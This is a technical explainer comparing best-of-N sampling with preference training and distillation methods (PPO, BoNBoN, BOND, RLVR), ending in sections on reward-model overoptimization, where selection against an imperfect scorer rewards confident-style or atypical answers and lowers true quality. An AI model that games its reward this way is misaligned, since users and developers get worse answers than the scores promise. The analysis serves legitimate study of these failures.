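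Drawing extra samples adds to the compute needed for each query, while a larger KL divergence does not. In WebGPT each sample is a complete browsing session of up to 100 actions, so best-of-64 could take thousands of actions to answer one question. If the gain in human preference grows with N in the same way as the best of N normally distributed scores, a win rate of 68% at N = 64 implies about 58% at N = 4, which is roughly the PPO model's win rate. One answer from the PPO model was therefore about as good as the best of four from the starting model.

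A developer with a fixed amount of compute for inference can also choose between a larger model and more samples. Nakano and colleagues found that it was usually efficient to select from several samples, but not from too many. Their efficient combinations were 4 samples from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion.

**Total cost.** Let T be the cost of the training run, measured in ordinary generations. Answering Q queries costs T + Q with the trained model and NQ with best-of-N, so training becomes cheaper once

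Q > T / (N − 1)

Both methods need the same preference labels and reward model, so these don't affect the comparison. In AlpacaFarm, PPO ran for 390 steps with 512 samples each, or about 200,000 samples in total. Counting both training and use, PPO generates fewer samples than best-of-16 after about 13,000 queries, and fewer than best-of-1,024 after about 195. Training also requires compute for weight updates. If these made each training sample take five times as much compute as an ordinary one, PPO would need about 67,000 queries before it used less compute than best-of-16.

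These numbers are small for a public chatbot but large for a researcher with a few hundred hard problems. They are also why Dubois and colleagues reported that generating samples, both for best-of-N and for training on its outputs, took more computing than anything else they did. Drawing 1,024 samples for each of their 805 test instructions takes about 824,000 generations, four times as many as the whole PPO run.

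### Who judged, and did longer answers win?

Rafailov and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries. People preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 picked DPO 47% of the time when the prompt asked which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the prompt also asked for conciseness. The human figure comes from 272 judgments and has a standard error of about three points, so the first GPT-4 prompt probably gave the wrong winner. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that with this prompt GPT-4 picked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and they used the conciseness prompt for their main results.

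GPT-4's judgments also overstated the benefit of training. People preferred PPO summaries to the starting model's 57% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 68% or 73% of the time, depending on the prompt.

A further problem arises when the judge also supplies the preferences that train the reward model. In one AlpacaFarm experiment, Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt for both. Best-of-1,024 then looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the result with people. GPT-4 labels far more consistently than a crowd does. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of repeated labels about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. A reward model can learn such regular preferences with few errors, so drawing more samples keeps raising the win rate. When they instead used a varied pool of 13 simulated judges and added random errors to the training labels, PPO led by 46.8% to 45.0%.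 This matches the order found with people, but the difference is within the margin of error.

When Nakano and colleagues compared best-of-64 answers with the top-voted Reddit answers, they hired new contractors as judges, gave them only brief instructions and removed the citations from the model's answers. The contractors preferred the best-of-64 answer 69% of the time, so its advantage doesn't depend on judges trained to apply the project's criteria. But they didn't include PPO in this test, so the result doesn't show whether best-of-64 or PPO is better.

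In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. But it makes the improvement over the starting model hard to interpret, because both methods roughly doubled the length of the answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, those of best-of-16 averaged 570, and those of PPO averaged 637. (Dubois and colleagues give the last figure in tokens, but they capped answers at 300 tokens, so it must be characters.) Length matters less when comparing PPO with best-of-16, because their average lengths differ by only about 12%.

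The same crowdworkers also preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO model to ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues attribute this surprising result to having told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a related automated evaluation without the limit, ChatGPT beat Davinci003 in 89% of comparisons, while the PPO model beat Davinci003 in 44%.

Length explains less of the gain in summarization, where Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to 48 tokens. To estimate win rates at equal lengths, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the labelers' choice from the two policies and the log of the length ratio, then set that log to zero. The win rate of their largest PPO model over human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of that model's lead over the model trained only on examples.

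### Do training and selection add up?

In theory, the gains from RLHF and best-of-N sampling should add together. If rewards are normally distributed, the ideal RLHF policy raises the average reward without narrowing the distribution. Best-of-16 would then gain 1.77σ over the trained model's average, the same as it gains over the starting model's.

In WebGPT, selecting among samples from the PPO model gave little benefit over selecting among samples from the starting model, and Nakano and colleagues left PPO out of their final system. They suggest two causes. First, PPO makes the model's outputs less varied, so there is less to choose from. If training halved the spread of the scores, best-of-16 would add 0.88σ instead of 1.77σ. Second, PPO and selection used the same reward model, so answers that score well because of its errors become more common during training, and selection then favors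 them again.

More varied samples would help with the first cause, and a different selector would help with the second. The WebGPT experiment can't separate the two causes because Nakano and colleagues used the same reward model for both steps.

Selection can greatly improve a trained model's results when the selector has information that training didn't provide. The DeepSeek model that Brown and colleagues tested on software issues had already gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Making 250 attempts per issue and checking them with a test suite still more than tripled the share it fixed. Those tests contain information about the particular bug that a general reward model lacks. Selecting by the same preferences used to train the model will probably help less.

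### What about current models?

Few direct comparisons appear to exist for models from 2025 and 2026. A fair test needs the model from before and after preference training, plus the reward model, and developers of leading systems rarely release all three. Even for a related method, fine-tuning on selected samples, Lambert notes that the literature has few details on how developers choose prompts and reward models.

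The older win rates are a poor guide to how the two methods would compare today, because PPO gained far less in those experiments than it could have. With normally distributed rewards, a policy 12 nats from the reference model can raise the average reward by up to 4.9σ, while best-of-64 raises it by about 2.3σ. In WebGPT, PPO moved about 12 nats from the reference model and still did worse with human judges. More accurate reward models and better training methods could put PPO ahead. A more accurate reward model would help selection too, but even a perfect one couldn't raise the gain at N = 64 above 2.3σ.

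Users of current chatbots mostly don't have to choose between the two methods, because the developer has already trained the model on human preferences. A user who draws 16 answers and keeps the best one is using both. How much the selection helps depends on whether the user's way of choosing adds information that the training lacked.

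## Can training make one sample as good as the best of N?

Best-of-N sampling generates and compares N samples for every query. A developer can instead train the model once, until a single sample is about as good as the best of N from the original model. Researchers call this distillation, a general term for training a model to reproduce the output of a slower procedure or a larger model. Best-of-N is a natural target because its win rate is almost the highest possible for its KL divergence from the original model.

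### When training pays for itself

As with PPO, training breaks even once the money saved by generating N − 1 fewer samples per query equals the cost of training. Suppose, with invented prices, that a training run costs 3,000 dollars and that generating and scoring one answer costs 0.2 cents. The 15 extra answers in best-of-16 then add 3 cents to each query, so training becomes cheaper after 100,000 queries. A developer who replaces the model every three months needs about 1,100 queries a day to break even before replacing it.

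This assumes that the trained model is as good as best-of-16. If it is only as good as best-of-6, it saves five samples per query instead of 15, and the break-even point rises to 300,000 queries. The break-even point therefore depends on the N that the trained model actually matches, which can be well below the N that the developer aimed for.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring of N answers to each training prompt, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. Meta did this for Llama 2 and, according to Amini and colleagues, repeated it over several rounds.

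Fine-tuning a model on best-of-N's outputs would work perfectly with unlimited data, because the model that gives those outputs the highest average log probability is the best-of-N distribution itself. The method works poorly with realistic amounts of data. Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the reference model. Amini and colleagues tried values of N from 10 to 600 on a task that rewarded positive movie reviews, and the fine-tuned models drifted too far from the reference model for the reward they gained.

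A likely reason is that a winning answer contains little information about why it won. The KL divergence of best-of-8 from the reference model is 1.2 nats. If an answer has 100 tokens and the reference model gave each one a probability of 37%, its exact wording contains about 100 nats of information, so most of what the model learns from the winner is its particular wording. The seven losing answers would help show why the winner was better, but this method discards them.

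### Learning from the best and the worst

BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose, also uses the lowest-scoring of the N samples. It relies on a constant that follows from the rank formula, by which best-of-N adds log N + (N−1) log u to the log probability of an answer of rank u. For two answers to the same prompt the log N cancels, so best-of-N widens the gap between their log probabilities by

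(N − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst)

The average of log u is −1/N for the best of N samples and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the worst. Subtracting one from the other gives an average widening of

(N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1))

The first part of the BoNBoN loss measures how much training has widened the log-probability gap between the best and worst of N samples, subtracts a constant and squares the result. The constant is 1 nat for N = 2, 5.5 nats for N = 4 and about 18.15 nats for N = 8. It depends only on N, so the developer doesn't have to tune a regularization strength, as they would with DPO.

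This part restricts only the ratio of the two probabilities, so both can fall without increasing the loss. With N = 8, the loss is zero if the best sample becomes e^10 times less likely and the worst e^28.15 times less likely. The lost probability moves to other answers, and Gui and colleagues found that these tended to be very long. They therefore add the winner fine-tuning loss, which keeps the best sample likely, with a weight of 0.005, at which the two parts contribute about equally.

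Drawing eight answers to each of the 106,754 dialogues in the training set takes about 854,000 generations. A model trained to answer with one sample saves seven generations per query compared with best-of-8, so it must answer about 122,000 queries to make up for this sampling alone. More generally, if training draws N samples for each of P prompts, making up for them takes slightly more than P queries, unless N is very small.

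### Training on the rank

Variational best-of-N, from Amini and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. It minimizes the KL divergence from the trained model to the best-of-N distribution. A close approximation to this is to maximize

(N − 1) · E[log u] − KL(trained model, reference model)

This is the RLHF objective with the reward model's score replaced by the logarithm of the answer's rank, and with β = 1/(N−1). Training has three steps:

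1. For each training prompt, draw M samples from the reference model and score them.
2. Let the model being trained answer the prompt, and estimate u as the share of the M samples that score lower.
3. Use PPO to raise the objective, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Raising an answer from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to log u, while raising it from the median to the 99th percentile adds 0.7. The training therefore pushes harder against bad answers than toward excellent ones. It also ignores the scale of the reward model's scores, just as best-of-N does.

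The target N is only a number in the objective, so a larger N doesn't require more samples. In the movie-review experiment, M = 32 samples for each of 5,000 training prompts were enough for competitive results. Generating all 160,000 took ten minutes on one GPU. If the trained model matched its target, it would save that many generations after about 17,800 queries at N = 10, or about 1,600 at N = 100. PPO takes additional compute, which Amini and colleagues measured to be the same as in ordinary RLHF.

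### Repeating best-of-2

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) avoids a large N by distilling best-of-2 into the model, then repeating this with each new model. The better of two answers that have each won a best-of-2 is the best of four, so each perfect round doubles the effective N. Ten perfect rounds would give the equivalent of best-of-1,024 from the original model. Real rounds are imperfect, so the actual gain will be smaller.

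BOND also minimizes a different quantity, the Jeffreys divergence, which is a weighted average of the KL divergences in both directions between best-of-N and the model. Winner fine-tuning minimizes only the divergence from best-of-N to the model, which penalizes the model for missing answers that best-of-N would return and can leave its outputs too spread out. Variational best-of-N minimizes only the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalizes answers that best-of-N would rarely return and can collapse the model onto a few outputs.

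In the practical version, J-BOND, each prompt gets one answer from the current model and two from an anchor, a slowly moving copy of it. The update does two main things:

- It makes the better of the two anchor answers more likely, as in winner fine-tuning.
- It gives the current model's answer a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if both anchor answers beat it, and zero otherwise.

The value −log 16 is chosen so that a median answer's average reward equals the log of its rank, log 0.5. Both anchor answers beat a median answer a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, which equals log 0.5. After each update, the anchor's weights move slightly toward the current model's, by 2% in the main experiments. The developer doesn't need to set N in advance but has to decide when to stop training.

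### How close do the trained models come?

| Method | Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters, dialogue and summaries | Best-of-8, with a win rate of 88.9% | Marginal gain over the reference model |
| BoNBoN | Pythia, 2.8 billion, dialogue | Best-of-8, with a win rate of 88.9% | Win rate of about 85% |
| Variational best-of-N | Pythia, 2.8 billion, summaries | Best-of-100 | Closest of the trained models, but below best-of-100 |
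| BOND | T5, summaries | Best-of-4, 8 and 16 | Both KL divergences from the target fell; quality not compared with best-of-N sampling |

Best-of-N would reach an 85% win rate with between five and six samples, so the BoNBoN model saves four or five samples per query instead of seven. Small shortfalls in win rate matter more at larger N. A model aimed at best-of-100 that wins 97% of comparisons instead of 99% only matches best-of-N with about 32 samples.

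In the test behind the BoNBoN figure, one reward model both ranked the training samples and judged the results. The figure therefore shows how well the model imitates selection by that score, and people might judge the answers differently. DPO models with similar win rates produced answers nearly twice as long, so BoNBoN stayed closer to the reference model's style. BoNBoN did less well in tests by Amini and colleagues. In their summarization experiment, it was competitive at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but its performance dropped sharply at 0.75 and 1.

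Amini and colleagues judged variational best-of-N with a separate, larger reward model, which makes the result more convincing. Their model clearly beat PPO at the two lower temperatures and did about as well at the higher ones. However, the comparison may not be well matched, because they paired N = 100 with β = 0.05 when their own formula gives N = 21 for that β, and the two methods' rewards are on different scales anyway.

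Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with standard reinforcement learning on Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. J-BOND scored 54.2% on GSM8K, compared with 45.4% for standard reinforcement learning, and 31.2% compared with 26.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In side-by-side judgments by Gemini, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, it led by 0.01 to 0.03. J-BOND also gained more reward per nat than variational best-of-N, but Sessa and colleagues had replaced that method's rank estimate with their own two-sample version, so the comparison doesn't show which published method is better.

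### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. With a perfect checker, training makes one sample as good as best-of-k if it raises the model's pass@1 to the reference model's pass@k. RLVR papers call the reference model the base model.

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.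 If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer.

In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove that one answer from their trained model gets at least the average reward of best-of-K from the model that generated the training samples, minus several error terms. The proof requires those samples to cover the trained model's answers well. As in BOND, the reference model has to be updated during training. When they kept it fixed, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 32.96, compared with 46.58 when they periodically replaced it with the current model.

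No training method can recover everything a checker provides at query time. Suppose a model has to guess a random four-digit code. If it can test each guess on the lock, 10,000 independent guesses have a 63% chance of including the code. A single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, no matter how many other locks the model has trained on. Training can replace selection only where the problem contains clues to the right answer.

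### Base models overtake at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), giving both increasing numbers of attempts at each problem. They tested models including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern for programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the share of problems solved with a single attempt kept rising while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

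They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Their paper was a best-paper runner-up at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

An invented set of 100 problems shows how a crossover can arise.

| Number of problems | Base model, success per attempt | Trained model, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
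| 60 | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | 2% | 30% |
| 20 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 57% on average and the base model 24.6%. At 20 attempts both reach about 70%. At 128 attempts the base model reaches 88%, while the trained model is still at 70%.

A crossover shows that the trained model rarely solves some problems that the base model solves more often, not that it has lost the ability to solve them. If its success rate on the 20 problems were 0.1% instead of zero, it would still be far behind at 128 attempts but would solve nearly all of them with 10,000. A drop in coverage is also a net figure, so gaining five problems and losing 15 looks the same as gaining none and losing ten. Yue and colleagues therefore also checked how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and found that the base models could already produce them.

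They also measured how far training fell short of best-of-k by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The gap was large and similar for all six algorithms they tested, including PPO and GRPO. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, often expanded the range of problems the student could solve, because the teacher's solutions contained reasoning that the student's own samples lacked.

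### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

At large k, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this explains the crossover. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with the DAPO algorithm, using an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. The trained model scored higher on this measure at every K up to 1,024.

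Rewarding only answers can improve reasoning because correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a problem use correct reasoning. Those attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and attempts with faulty reasoning reach it 10% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation is 0.44. In a large group, attempts with correct reasoning then have an average advantage of 1.46 and those with faulty reasoning −0.36, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely.

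The argument holds whenever correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But it applies only to training problems that the model sometimes solves. It doesn't imply that the model will solve a wider range of new problems, and it leaves open whether training suppresses some rare but valid approaches in favor of common ones.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about lucky answers and checked some of the reasoning by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 questions less than 5% of the time, and 24 of these had at least one correct chain of thought. For the trained model, 23 of 25 did. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. These checks make it unlikely that luck explains most of the base models' rare successes, but the AIME24 sample is very small.

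The automated judge covers far more attempts but makes mistakes, and even a few matter when K is large. If the samples include ten lucky answers and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such answers, the problem has a 40% chance of being counted as solved. The judge may also reject base-model reasoning that is sound but badly written or incomplete. Programming offers a cleaner test, because passing a full set of unit tests by luck is nearly impossible, but the evidence there is mixed. Yue and colleagues found crossovers, while Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

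Comparisons that stop at a small k can't show whether a trained model's lead lasts at larger k. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead up to k = 16, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead narrowed. Many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found occurred only above k = 16.

### When does training widen coverage?

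Studies from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on the task and the training data. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three of these studies and applies the same pass@k test to agent harnesses.

Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can widen coverage when the model uses tools. This is plausible because tools bring in outside information. If a base model almost never sends a database the right query, hundreds of attempts may all miss the same fact. A model that has learned to search in several steps can find that fact.

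In controlled experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that gains in coverage depend on what the model saw in pretraining and on how hard the training tasks are. Difficulty also matters in GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails or every answer succeeds. The most useful training problems are therefore ones the model can solve sometimes.

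Noukhovitch and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning improves models less on harder problems, and that adapting the sampling helps. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, drawing 100 answers instead of eight raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 8% to 63%.

The crossovers therefore probably result from how developers have trained these models, not from a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues call for larger-scale training and more interaction with an environment. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest current models. Wen and colleagues note that RLVR is so expensive that most studies have used models with at most 32 billion parameters.

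### Which model should a user choose?

The base model's advantage at large k helps only a user who can recognize the correct answer. In the invented example, the base model produces two or three correct answers in 128 attempts at a problem it solves 2% of the time, and a majority vote will usually pick a wrong answer that occurs more often. With voting, the base model therefore solves about 60 of the 100 problems, even if the vote is correct on every problem with a 40% success rate. The trained model should do at least as well with voting, and it solves 57 with a single attempt.

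An imperfect verifier has a similar problem. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the base model solves a question 2% of the time, only 29% of its accepted answers are correct. If the trained model solves a question 90% of the time, more than 99% of its accepted answers are correct.

The trained model also uses less compute to answer a problem. Even when an oracle picks the best answer, the base model needs five attempts per problem to match one attempt by the trained model. Most users have no oracle and want one good answer quickly, so the trained model suits them better even if its coverage is narrower.

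The base model is worth considering when a reliable check exists and a rare success is valuable, as when searching for a proof that software can verify. Kim and colleagues add that coverage matters when developers collect successful attempts as training data, because a problem with no successes contributes nothing. A user with a reliable check can also try the trained model first and use the base model only on the problems left unsolved.

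## When does drawing more samples make the answer worse?

A user who can't check answers has to rely on a reward model, and every reward model makes mistakes. The highest-scoring answer is probably better than average, but its score is probably too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. The error in the winning score tends to grow as we draw more samples. Whether the answer also gets worse depends on how the errors are distributed.

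### Random noise slows the gain but never reverses it

In the simplest model, the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. The true reward has standard deviation σ, and the error has mean zero and standard deviation τ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if a response scores s points above average, its true reward is above average by an expected

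s · σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true reward. If σ and τ are equal, a response that scores 3 points above the mean is on average only 1.5 points better, and the other 1.5 points are error.

The correlation between score and true reward is ρ = σ / √(σ² + τ²). If we measure each gain in its own standard deviations, the gain in true reward is ρ times the gain in score. The table gives the gains in points for σ = τ = 1, where ρ is 0.71.

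| N | Gain in score | Gain in true reward | Error in the winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The error in the winning score triples between N = 4 and N = 1,000, but so does the gain in true reward. This kind of noise wastes samples without making the answer worse. Best-of-1,000 with this scorer is about as good as best-of-55 with a perfect one.

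### A small flaw at the top is enough

*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives an exact formula that holds for any scorer without ties. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses whose score has rank u. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, integrating from 0 to 1

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts toward the highest ranks. If Q rises all the way to the top, as it does with independent normal errors, more samples always help. The true reward can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and it will eventually fall if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those just below them.

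Suppose a mathematics answer of rank u is right with probability u, except in the top 1%, where the reward model mostly rewarded a confident style and only 20% of answers are right.

| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49% |
| 4 | 4% | 77% |
| 11 | 10% | 83% |
| 64 | 47% | 61% |
| 256 | 92% | 26% |

Accuracy peaks at 11 samples, and best-of-256 does worse than a single sample. The flaw would barely affect the result of a standard reward model test, because only 2% of randomly chosen pairs include an answer from the top 1%. To find it, a developer has to rank many answers to each prompt by score and check how often the highest-ranked ones are right. Twenty answers per prompt are too few to isolate the flawed 1%, because the highest-ranked answer alone represents the top-scoring 5%.

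According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true reward can rise and then fall as N grows, but it can also rise steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then rise. In the paper's analysis, true reward changes direction at most once, so a developer with some measure of it can find the peak by searching over N.

### Heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on quality

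A response can get a very high score because it is excellent, because its score contains a large error, or through some of both. If errors are normally distributed, a combination is the most likely explanation. If they have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks with its size more slowly than any exponential, one enormous error is a far more likely explanation.

The next table compares two kinds of independent error, each with three times the variance of the true reward, so the correlation between score and true reward is 0.5 in both cases. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. All values are distances above the average, in standard deviations of the true reward.

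| Score | Expected true reward, normal error | Expected true reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed errors, about one response in a thousand scores above 10, so best-of-1,000 will often select one. Such scores hardly ever occur with normal errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses above it returns to the reference model's average. Best-of-N behaves similarly because its winner usually comes from around the top 1/N of scores. Under these assumptions, selection loses its whole benefit as N grows, but the result ends up no worse on average than a single sample.

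Current reward models don't appear to have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. Errors could in principle have heavier tails than the scores do, but that would be unusual. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring one they found had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the Llama model, so best-of-N would in practice never draw it.

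Errors can do damage without heavy tails if they depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and it adds normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the ordinary responses in between. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet responses that score 2 average a true reward of about 0.9, while those that score 4 average only about 0.3, because excellent responses are so rare that most responses scoring 4 are ordinary ones with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average approaches zero as the score keeps rising. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because ordinary responses with higher scores still tend to be better. Even so, the gain can't exceed 1 for any N.

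### An experiment with a reward model as the judge

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the true reward. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

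The responses came from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on examples of following instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy with best-of-N or with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and recorded the gold score along the way. It rose at first and later fell as they optimized harder. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, two formulas fit the gold scores:

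- Best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The reference model's average score is set to zero, and the constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold for very small d, because its slope approaches infinity as d approaches zero.

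The α term is what we would expect from the noise model. With independent normal errors, the true gain is about ρσ√(2 log N), which is roughly proportional to d. The β term measures the departure from that model. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this departure to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, which is compatible with Gao and colleagues' explanation. Both explanations are still conjectures.

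Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on more comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. When Gao and colleagues drew responses from a model with 6 billion parameters, optimization improved the responses less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

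The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, so its scores are imperfect too. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people actually want.

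### How many samples is that?

The slope of d(α − βd) is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α / (2β)

and the gain there is α²/(4β). Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log N − (N−1)/N = 4 gives N ≈ 147.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
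| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat around the peak. Best-of-16 gets 90% of the largest possible gain with about a ninth as many samples as the peak requires, so a small N is the better choice for a user who doesn't know where the peak is.

The best N is also hard to predict, because it grows exponentially with the KL divergence at the peak. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 147 samples to about 1,400 but raises the gain at the peak only from 1.0 to 1.25. An N that works well for one reward model can be far too large for a slightly worse one.

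### Equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization

In these experiments, reinforcement learning improved the gold score less than best-of-N did at the same KL divergence, and it needed more KL divergence before it overoptimized. Some of its KL divergence comes from changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, as in the earlier summarization runs, so needing more KL divergence to overoptimize doesn't make it safer.

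Best-of-N always samples from the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model grows only with log N. Each PPO update instead starts from the model that the previous update produced. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

Gao and colleagues found that the methods matched much more closely at equal proxy scores. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher than best-of-N's. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. In their tests, a KL penalty worked like stopping PPO early and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

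### What later work has confirmed and revised

Overoptimization also occurs when a program checks the answers, so it isn't an artifact of using a gold model. Yu and colleagues found a much steeper decline on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, than on GSM8K. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at N = 512. On MATH-500 it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. Much like Gao and colleagues, they blame atypical responses that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that an imperfect reward model can make best-of-N get worse beyond a critical N.

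The effect also appears outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested selection for models that turn images and instructions into actions. As N grew, the predicted scores of the selected candidates were increasingly too high.

The exact formulas are less certain than the finding that answer quality rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. The formula fit well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fit about as well, so the data don't show that each kind of method follows its own formula.

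Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the largest gain that the data can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove for normally distributed rewards that the average gain is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

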